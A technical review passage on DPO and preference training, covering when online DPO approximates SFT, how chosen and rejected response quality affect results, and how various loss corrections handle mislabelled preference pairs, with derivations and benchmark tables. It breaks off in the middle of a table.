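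### When DPO becomes imitation

The theorem about SFT concerns a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the model being trained generates a new rejected response at each step. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the reward gap. For small gaps, this weight is about $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{g}{4}$.

The constant part of the weight gives half an SFT step on the chosen response and half a reversed SFT step on the rejected one. Since the model itself samples the rejected responses, the reversed steps average to zero, for the same reason that SFT on a model's own full-distribution samples does nothing on average. The part of the weight that depends on the rejected response's reward contributes a pull towards the reference model. Together they give

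$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the pull towards the reference has a weight of only 0.05, so the update is close to plain SFT on the chosen responses. It still gives less weight to chosen responses that have already become more likely, but Pan and colleagues treat this effect as a small correction.

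The result needs several assumptions:

- The gaps must stay small. At a gap of 2, the approximate weight is zero and the true weight is 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 500-token response reaches that gap if its log-probability changes by only 0.04 per token.
- The rejected responses must come from the current model, sampled from its full distribution. If a weaker model writes them, the reversed steps don't average to zero.
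- The chosen and rejected responses must be independent given the prompt. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, the model wrote both responses and a comparator chose between them, so the rejected ones were no longer typical samples from the model.

The same algebra applies when the model in training samples the chosen responses and a fixed source supplies the rejected ones. The steps on the chosen responses then average to zero at first, and the push away from the rejected source remains. The theorem therefore covers only one arrangement of the data and doesn't show that the chosen response dominates DPO in general. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can come to dominate, because the logarithm in the loss amplifies its effect as its probability falls.

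An earlier method, SPIN, used nearly the same arrangement as the theorem. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced it as a way to train a model to prefer human-written responses to those from its previous version. Each round minimises the DPO loss on these pairs, as *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) explains. Training converges only when the model's distribution matches that of the human data, so the human data limit how good the model can become, as they would in SFT.

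Two methods with the same ceiling can still differ in efficiency. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), a variant of SPIN trained on 50,000 examples averaged 42.56% across a set of benchmarks. SFT averaged 40.65% with the same number of examples and 42.01% with 200,000.

### Varying the chosen and rejected responses separately

Pan and colleagues started from the 8B Tülu 3 model after SFT, the same student that Geng and colleagues used. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. A 27B reward model scored the available responses, and they kept five per prompt, ranked from best to worst. In some DPO runs, they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In others, they always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one.

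The table shows the results on UltraFeedback. The gap is the difference in average reward-model score, and the last column averages scores on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

| Chosen | Rejected | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
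| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the chosen response mattered more than that of the rejected one. Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. Training on pairs with the best response chosen and a high-quality one rejected gave a better score than training on pairs with a high-quality response chosen and the worst one rejected, although the quality gap in the first set of pairs was less than half as wide.

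The other four benchmarks support the claim less well. On each, pairing a high-quality chosen response with the worst rejected response beat pairing the best chosen response with a high-quality rejected one. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend when only the rejected response changed, but on UltraFeedback the scores for AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval fell each time the rejected response got better. The Open Assistant 2 results fit their view more closely. Changing the rejected response moved the AlpacaEval 2 score only between 19.2 and 20.9, while improving the chosen response from low to best raised it from 15.2 to 20.9.

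Improving the chosen response also widens the gap if the rejected one stays the same, so Pan and colleagues built more UltraFeedback datasets with matched gaps. At a gap of about 3.5, raising the average score of the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the AlpacaEval 2 result from 24.3 to 33.0. At a gap of about 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 increased the result from 21.3 to 28.4. When they kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the rejected ones, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in a second comparison added 0.8.

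This is their best evidence that a wide gap isn't enough. However, they define quality by a reward model's scores and measure most of the effect on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the responses. Both models probably score some of the same traits highly, which would make the chosen response look more important than it is for mathematics or knowledge.

Pan and colleagues also replaced one response in 10% of pairs with the student's best of eight attempts, which became the chosen response if it outscored the original one. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the existing chosen responses were the best available, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were weaker.

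### Online DPO and continued SFT

To test the theorem, Pan and colleagues trained the student on the best responses in two ways, with continued SFT and with online DPO. Ordinary DPO, which pairs the same chosen responses with the worst responses as the rejected ones, is a useful third comparison. "OA2" is Open Assistant 2 and "UF" is UltraFeedback.

| Training | OA2: AlpacaEval 2 | OA2: other four | UF: AlpacaEval 2 | UF: other four |
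|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 65.0 | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Continued SFT | 18.7 | 64.4 | 35.8 | 68.1 |
| Online DPO | 19.0 | 64.6 | 37.6 | 68.6 |
| DPO, worst rejected | 20.9 | 65.5 | 36.5 | 71.2 |

Online DPO and SFT gave similar results, as the theorem predicts, though online DPO did slightly better in nine of the ten individual benchmark comparisons. The largest difference was 1.8 points.

Ordinary DPO did better than both on the other four benchmarks. On UltraFeedback it gained 6.2 points over the untrained student, twice the 3.1 points from SFT. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT alone produced nearly all of the gain. So with the same good responses, adding poor rejected ones improved the student more than imitation alone did, by an amount that depended on the skill.

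### The reply from experiments with weak data

Geng and colleagues found that the benefit of better chosen responses levelled off once those responses matched the student's own in quality, and that DPO with a 3B model's responses as chosen beat SFT on a 72B model's responses. If the chosen responses limited how good the student could become, better ones should keep producing better students.

Their AlpacaEval 2 scores are the most direct evidence against the ceiling. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses in their best dataset, scores 17.8. The student rose from 12.2 to 36.1 after learning to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to those of a 1.5B model. It reached only 32.8 with the original Tülu 3 preference data, which has better chosen responses. Pan and colleagues' best pairs also gave a score close to 36.1, with less than a sixth as many prompts as Geng and colleagues used.

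In Olmo 3, SFT on the chosen responses hurt performance, while DPO improved it. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the 32B model's responses were worse than the data the student had already imitated. DPO should fail in this situation if it amounts to SFT on the chosen responses. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the rejected responses came from a much weaker model than the student.

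Lee and colleagues found support for both views. They took the rejected responses from a 3B model and tried chosen responses from models of up to 49B parameters. As the chosen responses improved, their student's mathematics scores barely changed, much like the plateau Geng and colleagues found. Scores in science and coding, which the training problems didn't cover, kept rising. But the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses also grew, from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale for how well each reasoning step follows from the last. The gains could therefore come from the better chosen responses or from the wider gap.

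### Whether the findings conflict

Both groups trained the same 8B student, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement, but the range of quality among the chosen responses might. Geng and colleagues knew how the models that wrote their chosen responses compared with the student on the benchmarks. Pan and colleagues don't report how their reward model would score the student's own responses. If Pan and colleagues' low and medium responses were worse than the student's, much of the benefit they found would come from the range where Geng and colleagues also expect a benefit.

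The results of SFT roughly indicate how the best responses compared with the student's own. SFT on UltraFeedback nearly tripled the student's AlpacaEval 2 score but slightly lowered its MMLU and IFEval scores. The best responses were probably far better than the student's at answering open-ended requests and no better in other respects, a difference that a single quality score would not show.

The two groups' gaps may also cover different ranges. If most of the gaps between the reward-model scores were already past the point where Geng and colleagues' gains levelled off, widening them would have added little. The two sets of gaps can't be compared directly, because Geng and colleagues measured theirs with GPT-4o's ratings, which use a different scale.

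Finally, the rejected responses came from different sources. Geng and colleagues took both responses from one model family, so the two probably shared many errors. Pan and colleagues sorted responses from a mixture of models, whose errors were probably less alike. In the linear theory, a rejected response helps most when it contains the student's own errors, and a low score doesn't show that those errors are present.

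### An experiment that would separate the views

Let $q_w$ and $q_l$ be the average quality of the chosen and rejected responses, and suppose that the trained model's score is a constant plus $a\,q_w - b\,q_l$. This can also be written as

$$a\,q_w - b\,q_l = (a - b)\,q_w + b\,(q_w - q_l)$$

If only the gap matters, $a = b$, and if only the chosen response matters, $b = 0$. Pan and colleagues' results give rough estimates of $a$ and $b$. The table shows the gain in benchmark points per point of reward-model score, calculated from the runs furthest apart in quality.

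| Prompts and benchmark | Better chosen response ($a$) | Worse rejected response ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant 2, AlpacaEval 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Open Assistant 2, other four | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| UltraFeedback, other four | 0.7 | 0.4 |

In every row, the chosen response had about two to six times as much effect as the rejected response, but the rejected response always had some effect. However, these figures are averages over a wide range, and a straight-line fit can't show an effect levelling off.

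A better test would keep the student fixed and train it on a grid of datasets. The chosen responses would be worse than the student's own, equal to them or better, with several sizes of gap at each level, including zero. The student's responses would need to be scored on the same scale. An SFT run at each level of chosen quality would show whether imitation helps or harms the student. The most informative comparison would be between weak chosen responses with a wide gap and strong ones with a narrow gap. The delta learning hypothesis predicts that the weak responses can still improve the student, while the idea of a ceiling predicts that they can't.

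*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested pairs with no gap, meaning that both responses had the same score. It compared training on 2,000 pairs of good responses with training on 2,000 pairs of poor ones. Llama 3 8B won 2.68% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after DPO on the good pairs and 2.88% after DPO on the poor ones. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 4.20% and 3.27%. Good chosen responses therefore made little difference without a gap, but with so few pairs and such low win rates, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

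The responses in every dataset in the grid would also need to come from the same mixture of models. Curci and colleagues trained a 1B OLMo 2 model on response pairs in which one fixed model wrote all the chosen responses and a smaller one wrote all the rejected ones. The larger models wrote better responses, so the pairs had a quality gap, and some of the chosen responses came from models as large as 32B. Averaged over several such pairs of models, the trained model's score on four benchmarks still fell by 0.14 points, while preference data from many models raised it by 4.80.

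## How much mislabelling preference training tolerates

A good response helps preference training only if it is correctly labelled as the better of the pair. Wu and colleagues argue that DPO is robust to low-quality responses but needs a correction when pairs are labelled in the wrong order. Researchers have since proposed many such corrections. The harm from wrong labels depends at least as much on whether the errors follow a pattern as on how many there are.

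### What random flips do to the target

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and a recording error then reverses each label with probability $e$. The data show A as the winner if people preferred A and the label survived, or if they preferred B and the label flipped:

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. As long as $e$ is below one half, $\tilde p$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so random flips bring every preference closer to even without reversing any.

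With unlimited data, the DPO loss is lowest where the reward gap equals the log-odds of $\tilde p$, the preference probability after label flips. If the true probability is $p = 0.9$ and the flip rate is $e = 0.2$, then $\tilde p = 0.74$, and the target gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The gap shrinks most for the clearest preferences. At this flip rate, even a unanimous preference appears in only 80% of labels, so no target gap can exceed 1.39. At a flip rate of 40%, none can exceed 0.41.

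*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same relation and concludes that DPO doesn't tolerate noise, because the best model's predictions shift in proportion to $e$. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward ranks all responses correctly, the best model under the RLHF objective earns more true reward than the reference model. By this weaker standard, training tolerates random label flips at rates below one half, though they reduce the improvement.

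Flipped labels also make the comparisons inconsistent. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, so that under the Bradley–Terry model A beats C 98.8% of the time. After 20% of labels flip, the reward gaps that would fit each pair are 1.05 for A and B, 1.05 for B and C, and 1.34 for A and C. No set of rewards fits all three, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. If the data compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards still rank the responses correctly.

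### Why training falls short of this result

A training set usually has one label per pair, so it records a single win rather than the 74% rate at which A wins. For a single label, the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the reward gap, keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. A model flexible enough to distinguish individual pairs can therefore fit every label, including the wrong ones. The gap settles at 1.05, which corresponds to a 74% win rate, only if the model has to treat many similar pairs alike.

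Flips also increase the amount of data that training needs. A flip rate of $e$ multiplies the average signal in a label by $1-2e$ but leaves its random variation about as large, so reaching the same precision takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons. *Provably Robust DPO* proves a bound with this factor for its corrected loss, assuming a simple kind of model and a starting point that covers the relevant responses well. The factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. It is 9 at a flip rate of one in three, which is roughly how often the larger model's answer was the wrong one in the reasoning pairs described earlier.

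Repeated passes over the data make wrong labels more influential. At the start all pairs have equal weight, so with 20% of labels flipped, the correct ones carry 80% of the total weight. Once the model has a gap of 2 in the true direction on every pair, DPO's weighting favours the flipped labels, which then carry about 65% of the total. They overtake the correct ones at a gap of $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels flipped, or 1.39 here. This only pulls the gap back towards this value if the model can't tell the pairs apart, but a model that can starts to learn the wrong labels one by one. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the same late phase, in which flipped labels increasingly dominate the gradient and DPO tends to memorise them.

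The most serious problem is that label flips can depend on content. Suppose annotators misjudge 80% of the pairs in which the worse answer is longer, these pairs make up a quarter of the data, and all other pairs are judged correctly. The overall error rate is again 20%, but in the affected pairs a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.26, which gives target log-odds of −1.05. More data with the same errors would only make the model more likely to learn the reversed order.

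Labelling errors do less harm when they fall mostly on close calls. An annotator who perceives only half of every difference in reward will often choose wrongly between similar responses, but this only halves the log-odds, so the better response is still more likely to be chosen.

### Poor responses and wrong labels need opposite settings

Wu and colleagues base their claim about low-quality responses on distributionally robust optimisation, a technique that trains for the least favourable data within a set distance of the observed data. They rewrite the RLHF objective as a search for the highest reward within a KL distance $\eta$ of the reference model. If the SFT data contained poor responses, the reference model has learned from them, and a larger $\eta$ lets training move further away. The matching value of $\beta$ is

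$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(r)}{2\eta}}$$

where the numerator is the variance of the reward across the reference model's responses. If that variance is 1, a distance of 2 corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$ and a distance of 50 to $\beta = 0.1$.

Wu and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ worked better when the starting model was worse. On a task of writing positive film reviews, when all the SFT data were of low quality, $\beta = 0.01$ gave better results than 0.1. On HH-RLHF, they mixed rejected responses into the SFT data, and the best $\beta$ fell as the share of these responses rose.

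The RLHF objective is less closely related to robust optimisation than the name suggests. It selects the model with the highest reward within a set distance of the starting model, whereas robust optimisation selects the one that performs best in the worst case. The experiments support a simpler explanation, that a model with a poor starting point needs to be allowed to move away from it.

A small $\beta$ lets the model move further from its reference model, which is risky when labels are wrong. With 40% of the film-review labels flipped, lowering $\beta$ didn't restore the performance the model reached with clean labels. Ye and colleagues also found that a small $\beta$ made their model worse when a weak comparator supplied the labels. One setting of $\beta$ can't suit both a poor reference model and unreliable comparisons, so wrongly ordered pairs need a separate correction.

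### Corrections that assume a flip rate

Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's developers, proposed for DPO in 2023, treats every label as having a probability $e$ of being wrong. With $L(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$ for the DPO loss, the smoothed loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,L(g) + e\,L(-g)$$

The label-smoothed loss gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(-g) - e$, where $g$ is the preference gap and $e$ is the assumed rate of mislabelling. This weight reaches zero at $g = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$ and is negative beyond it, so training moves each gap toward a finite target (1.39 for $e = 0.2$) instead of widening it indefinitely.

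Smoothing doesn't undo the effect of flips, however. The data have already shrunk the preference from 0.90 to 0.74, and the loss shrinks it again to 0.64, so the target gap drops from 1.05 to 0.59. *Provably Robust DPO* removes this bias by changing a sign and rescaling:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(g) - e\,L(-g)}{1-2e}$$

This works because averaging over label flips recovers the DPO loss on correct labels. With probability $1-e$, the label is correct and the numerator is $(1-e)L(g) - eL(-g)$. With probability $e$, the label is flipped and the numerator is $(1-e)L(-g) - eL(g)$. In the average, the $L(-g)$ terms cancel and $L(g)$ has the coefficient $(1-e)^2 - e^2 = 1-2e$, so dividing by $1-2e$ leaves $L(g)$.

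The correction holds only on average. It weights each pair by $\sigma(-g) + \frac{e}{1-2e}$, so training pushes harder on every label, right or wrong, and relies on right labels outnumbering wrong ones. The second term keeps the weight from falling to zero as the gap $g$ grows, so the loss on a single pair decreases without limit, and the method does nothing to stop a flexible model from memorising wrong labels. Random flips also add a variance of $\frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2}\,g^2$ to the loss, which is $0.14g^2$ at a flip rate of 10% and $6g^2$ at 40%.

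Robust DPO did well in its first tests. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, GPT-2 large trained with robust DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99 out of 1 after 1,000 steps, the same as with ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. The pairs differed clearly in sentiment, and robust DPO was given the flip rate.

The true rate of mislabelling in HH-RLHF is unknown, but of the four assumed rates tried, 10% worked best. Training with that value improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over the SFT model's by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing.

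### Corrections that rely on the model's own ranking

Another approach is to give less weight to labels that the model itself doubts. Dr. DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, replaces the average loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr}} = -\beta' \log\, \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-L(g)/\beta')\big]$$

where the average runs over pairs. This multiplies each pair's DPO weight by a factor proportional to $\exp(-L(g)/\beta')$, so pairs with a high loss count for less. Take two pairs, a correct one with a loss of 0.1 and a flipped one with a loss of 1. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the factors are about 2 and 0. With the default, $\beta' = 1$, they are 1.42 and 0.58. As $\beta'$ grows, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

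Nishimori and colleagues instead use symmetric losses, for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$. If $R$ is the average loss on correct labels, the average on randomly flipped ones is

$$(1-e)R + e(K-R) = (1-2e)R + eK$$

A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is constant, where $z$ is the margin by which the model favours the response labelled as preferred. With a symmetric loss, if labels are flipped at random with probability $e < 1/2$, any change to the model that lowers the expected loss on clean labels also lowers it on the noisy ones. The same model therefore minimizes both, and training doesn't require knowing $e$. The sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-z)$, is symmetric, but the DPO loss isn't.

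At the default $\beta' = 1$, Dr. DPO has the same minimum over a whole dataset as the sigmoid loss, because the quantity inside Dr. DPO's logarithm is the average of $\sigma(g)$. It therefore has the same resistance to random label flips.

Nishimori and colleagues also consider labels whose error rate depends on whether the better response comes first or second. Since swapping two responses reverses their label, the two error rates can be averaged into one. If the better response comes first in 80% of pairs, and annotators label all of these correctly but mislabel half of the rest, the average error rate is 10%. This averaging works only if position is unrelated to content. If an annotator favours one model's answers wherever they appear, the errors stay concentrated on the pairs in which that model did worse.

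ROPO combines a cautious weight with filtering. Its weight on a pair is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\;\sigma(-g)\,\big(1 + \alpha\,\sigma(g)\big)$$

This is a mixture of DPO's weight and the sigmoid loss's weight, and $\alpha$ controls the sigmoid loss's share. Between rounds of training, ROPO discards the pairs with the highest losses but keeps their prompts by sampling new responses to them.

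The table shows how strongly each loss acts on a pair, relative to its effect on a pair with a gap of zero. A negative gap means the model ranks the pair against its label. The values use $e = 0.2$ for label smoothing and robust DPO, $\beta' = 1$ for Dr. DPO and $\alpha = 10$ for ROPO.

| Reward gap | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.99 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 2.64 | 2.27 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.64 |
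| Robust DPO | 1.59 | 1.46 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Dr. DPO, sigmoid loss | 0.03 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| ROPO | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

Unlike DPO, Dr. DPO gives a pair with a gap of −2 no more weight than a pair with a gap of 2. This protects the model from a wrong label on a pair it already ranks correctly. But a gap of −2 can also mean that the label is right and the model is wrong. In that case, Dr. DPO gives less weight to the pairs the model has most to learn from.

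Zhu and colleagues show that this trade-off changes during training. For random flips, they find that reducing the weight of suspicious pairs helps once the flip rate $e$ exceeds the average of $\sigma(-g)$. At the start, every gap $g$ is zero and the average is one half, so at any flip rate below one half the method removes more good signal than noise. With 20% of labels flipped and a similar gap on every pair, the method begins to help at a gap of 1.39, which is also where flipped labels would otherwise begin to outweigh correct ones.

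A high loss is also an unreliable sign of a wrong label while the model is still learning. Liang and colleagues calculate how close a model must be to its optimum for DPO to give every flipped pair a higher loss than a correct one. If 30% of labels are flipped and the better response is truly preferred only 60% of the time, the model's predicted preference probabilities must be within four percentage points of their optimal values.

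In 2024, Liang and colleagues reported that flipping 40% of the labels reduced ROPO's win rate by at most 4%. ROPO has not been this stable in every later test. In 2026, Cho and colleagues compared several methods with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. ROPO won only 46.7% of comparisons on average and 12.7% in its worst case.

### Separation in the data

Most theory about noisy labels describes models trained to convergence. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study shorter training, in which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. Their results cover ordinary DPO and several related losses, without correction for noise.

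They represent each prompt by the vector of $d$ numbers that the model computes just before it chooses its next token. These vectors form two clusters on a sphere. In one cluster the preferred response is a particular token, and in the other it is the opposite token. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions and the dataset has $N$ pairs, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

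$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{as long as}\quad e \le \tfrac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

The flip rate doesn't appear in the bound on the left. It only has to stay below a threshold, which approaches one half as the dataset grows. Near one half, the average error rises roughly in a straight line towards 50%.

The bound depends strongly on how well the data separate. In Im and Li's simulations, $d$ was 512. The exponent is then about −34 for tight clusters with $\gamma = 1$, but only −0.75 for loose ones with $\gamma = 1/8$, where the bound guarantees almost nothing. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of pairs needed to stay below the threshold grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2e)^2\big)$. The factor $1/(1-2e)^2$ is the same as before, and it multiplies $1/\gamma^2$, so data with both loose clusters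 and a high flip rate need many more pairs than data with only one of these problems.

Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements that do or don't express a given attitude. The average vectors of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that can't communicate), but only 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the first attitude, while on the second it soon began to fall almost linearly. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the two kinds of statement better for both attitudes and resisted noise best. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B separated them least and resisted noise worst. Im and Li suggest that developers measure this separation before training and choose a noise-aware method if it is low.

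The theory helps explain why DPO can still work when many labels are randomly flipped, if training is short. But it covers one-token answers and the ranking of new pairs, and long responses to varied prompts may not form two distinct clusters. Im and Li prove similar results for labels that are wrong mostly when the two responses are nearly equally good, but not for a bias that reverses a whole class of clear preferences.

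### Random and systematic flips in experiments

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random label flips with flips based on length, which made shorter responses appear better. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF with each kind of flip. The table shows the percentage of test pairs on which each model agreed with the original labels. GAPO is their method.

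| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

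Randomly flipping up to 20% of the preference labels lowered DPO's score by about a point. Flipping 10% based on length lowered the score more than flipping 40% at random. The score was slightly higher with 20% flipped by length than with 10%, so the exact figures probably vary from run to run.

Dr. DPO probably collapses under length-based flips because "shorter is better" is an easy rule to learn. A model that has learned it gives flipped pairs a positive gap. Correct labels that contradict the rule then look like errors, and Dr. DPO reduces their weight. If the longer response was originally better in half of the pairs, flipping 40% of all labels reverses 80% of the labels in that half, so most of them favour the wrong response.

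These accuracies also understate the damage, because the test labels contain errors too. Im and Li cite estimates that about 25% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, correcting for them with the flip formula raises DPO's measured accuracy of 63.3% to 76.6% and its 57.0% to 64.0%, so the measured drop of six points would be a real drop of nearly 13.

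GAPO builds on SimPO. At each training step, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average gap, then gives less weight to the pairs whose gaps fall most. The weights separate wrong labels from right ones only modestly. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, 30.1% of the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% of the highest-weighted fifth. Calculating the weights roughly doubles training time.

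Ranking test pairs is easier than writing better responses. Cho, Kim and Kim trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with and without 20% of the labels flipped at random. The flips lowered SimPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.1% to 25.1% and GAPO's from 35.7% to 27.8%. GAPO still scored higher than SimPO, but its win rate fell slightly more. Dr. DPO scored 27.4% when trained on the same flipped data.

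In the original experiments of Wu and colleagues, Dr. DPO's win rate on HH-RLHF rose from 56.7% with the original labels to 61.7% with 40% of them flipped. The theory does not predict that wrong labels help, so differences of a few points between single runs deserve little trust.

Zhu and colleagues' method, PORT, ranks every token in a batch by its probability under the model and reduces the weight of positions where the rejected response's token ranks far above the chosen one's. The table shows win rates judged by a GPT model, first for two models trained on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, then for HH-RLHF with two kinds of error. They repeated one set of comparisons with three random seeds, and the standard deviations were about one point.

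| Method | Llama 2 7B, 30% random | Qwen3 4B, 30% random | HH-RLHF, 40% random | HH-RLHF, 40%, mainly close calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8 | 46.3 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Label smoothing | 60.5 | 46.9 | – | – |
| Robust DPO | 62.1 | 50.4 | – | – |
| Dr. DPO | 61.6 | 52.5 | 61.8 | 58.5 |
| PORT | 67.6 | 53.6 | 65.9 | 62.5 |

All the corrected methods beat DPO, though label smoothing barely did so on Qwen3. When the flip rate on HH-RLHF rose from 20% to 40%, DPO fell from 59.3% to 53.4% and PORT from 68.5% to 65.9%. The corrected methods did worse when errors fell mainly on close calls than when they were random, probably because the model's own ranking provides little information about such pairs. With the settings Zhu and colleagues chose, PORT's weights lie between about 1.1 and 2.0. Weights above one also act like a larger $\beta$, which may account for part of PORT's gain.

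PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues at KAIST, goes further and reverses labels it judges to be wrong. For each pair it computes $z$, the number of standard deviations by which the pair's gap lies above or below a running average. It then divides the pair between three treatments in proportion to

$$c_1\,e^{z/\tau}\ \text{(keep)}, \qquad c_2\,e^{-z/\tau}\ \text{(reverse)}, \qquad c_3\,e^{-|z|/\tau'}\ \text{(tie)}$$

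where the constants set how readily it uses each treatment. "Keep" applies the DPO loss, "reverse" applies it with the responses swapped, and "tie" discourages a large gap in either direction.

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B models on data with randomly flipped labels and compared their responses with those of a DPO model trained on clean labels. With 30% of labels flipped, the PLC-DPO model won 61.9% of comparisons, the ROPO model 56.9% and the Dr. DPO model 33.8%. The test had only 80 questions, so PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO could be chance, but its lead over Dr. DPO is too large to be chance. Across all 57 combinations, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data, while the next-best method won 55.5%.

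Part of PLC-DPO's benefit may not come from finding wrong labels. It assigned 26.5% of the total weight to reversal when only 5% of labels had been flipped, and 47.0% when 30% had been. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the method also compares each gap with the average, so a pair with a positive but below-average gap counts as evidence of a flip. Even so, on UltraFeedback without added flips, removing reversal lowered the average win rate on four test sets from 59.0% to 51.6%. Removing both the initial period of ordinary DPO and a rule that limits uncertain corrections lowered it to 48.9%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a model's estimates of which labels are wrong are unreliable early in training.

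Dr. DPO, ROPO and PLC-DPO all use the model's own ranking to decide which labels to trust. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking can be unreliable when the model and its reference share systematic errors. A weak supervisor's mistakes may well become shared errors of this sort, particularly if the model has already imitated that supervisor's responses. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, losses designed for noisy comparisons scored within about a point of ordinary DPO.

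## Whether the gain comes from the order of the pair or from pushing responses down

Correcting wrong labels is worthwhile only if models learn from the order of the responses in each pair. Lee and colleagues trained a model to prefer incorrect mathematics solutions to correct ones, and its score still rose slightly, which casts doubt on whether models learn from that order. DPO pushes down one response in every pair, and perhaps this helps a model regardless of which response it pushes down.

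### Where the probability goes

A downward push on a token is an SFT step in reverse. If the rejected token $l$ has probability $p_l$ and any other token $k$ has probability $p_k$, a step of size $\eta$ changes their raw scores by

$$\Delta_l = -\eta\,(1 - p_l), \qquad \Delta_k = +\eta\, p_k$$

The tokens that were already most likely therefore get the largest increases. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ for a model with four possible tokens.

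| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
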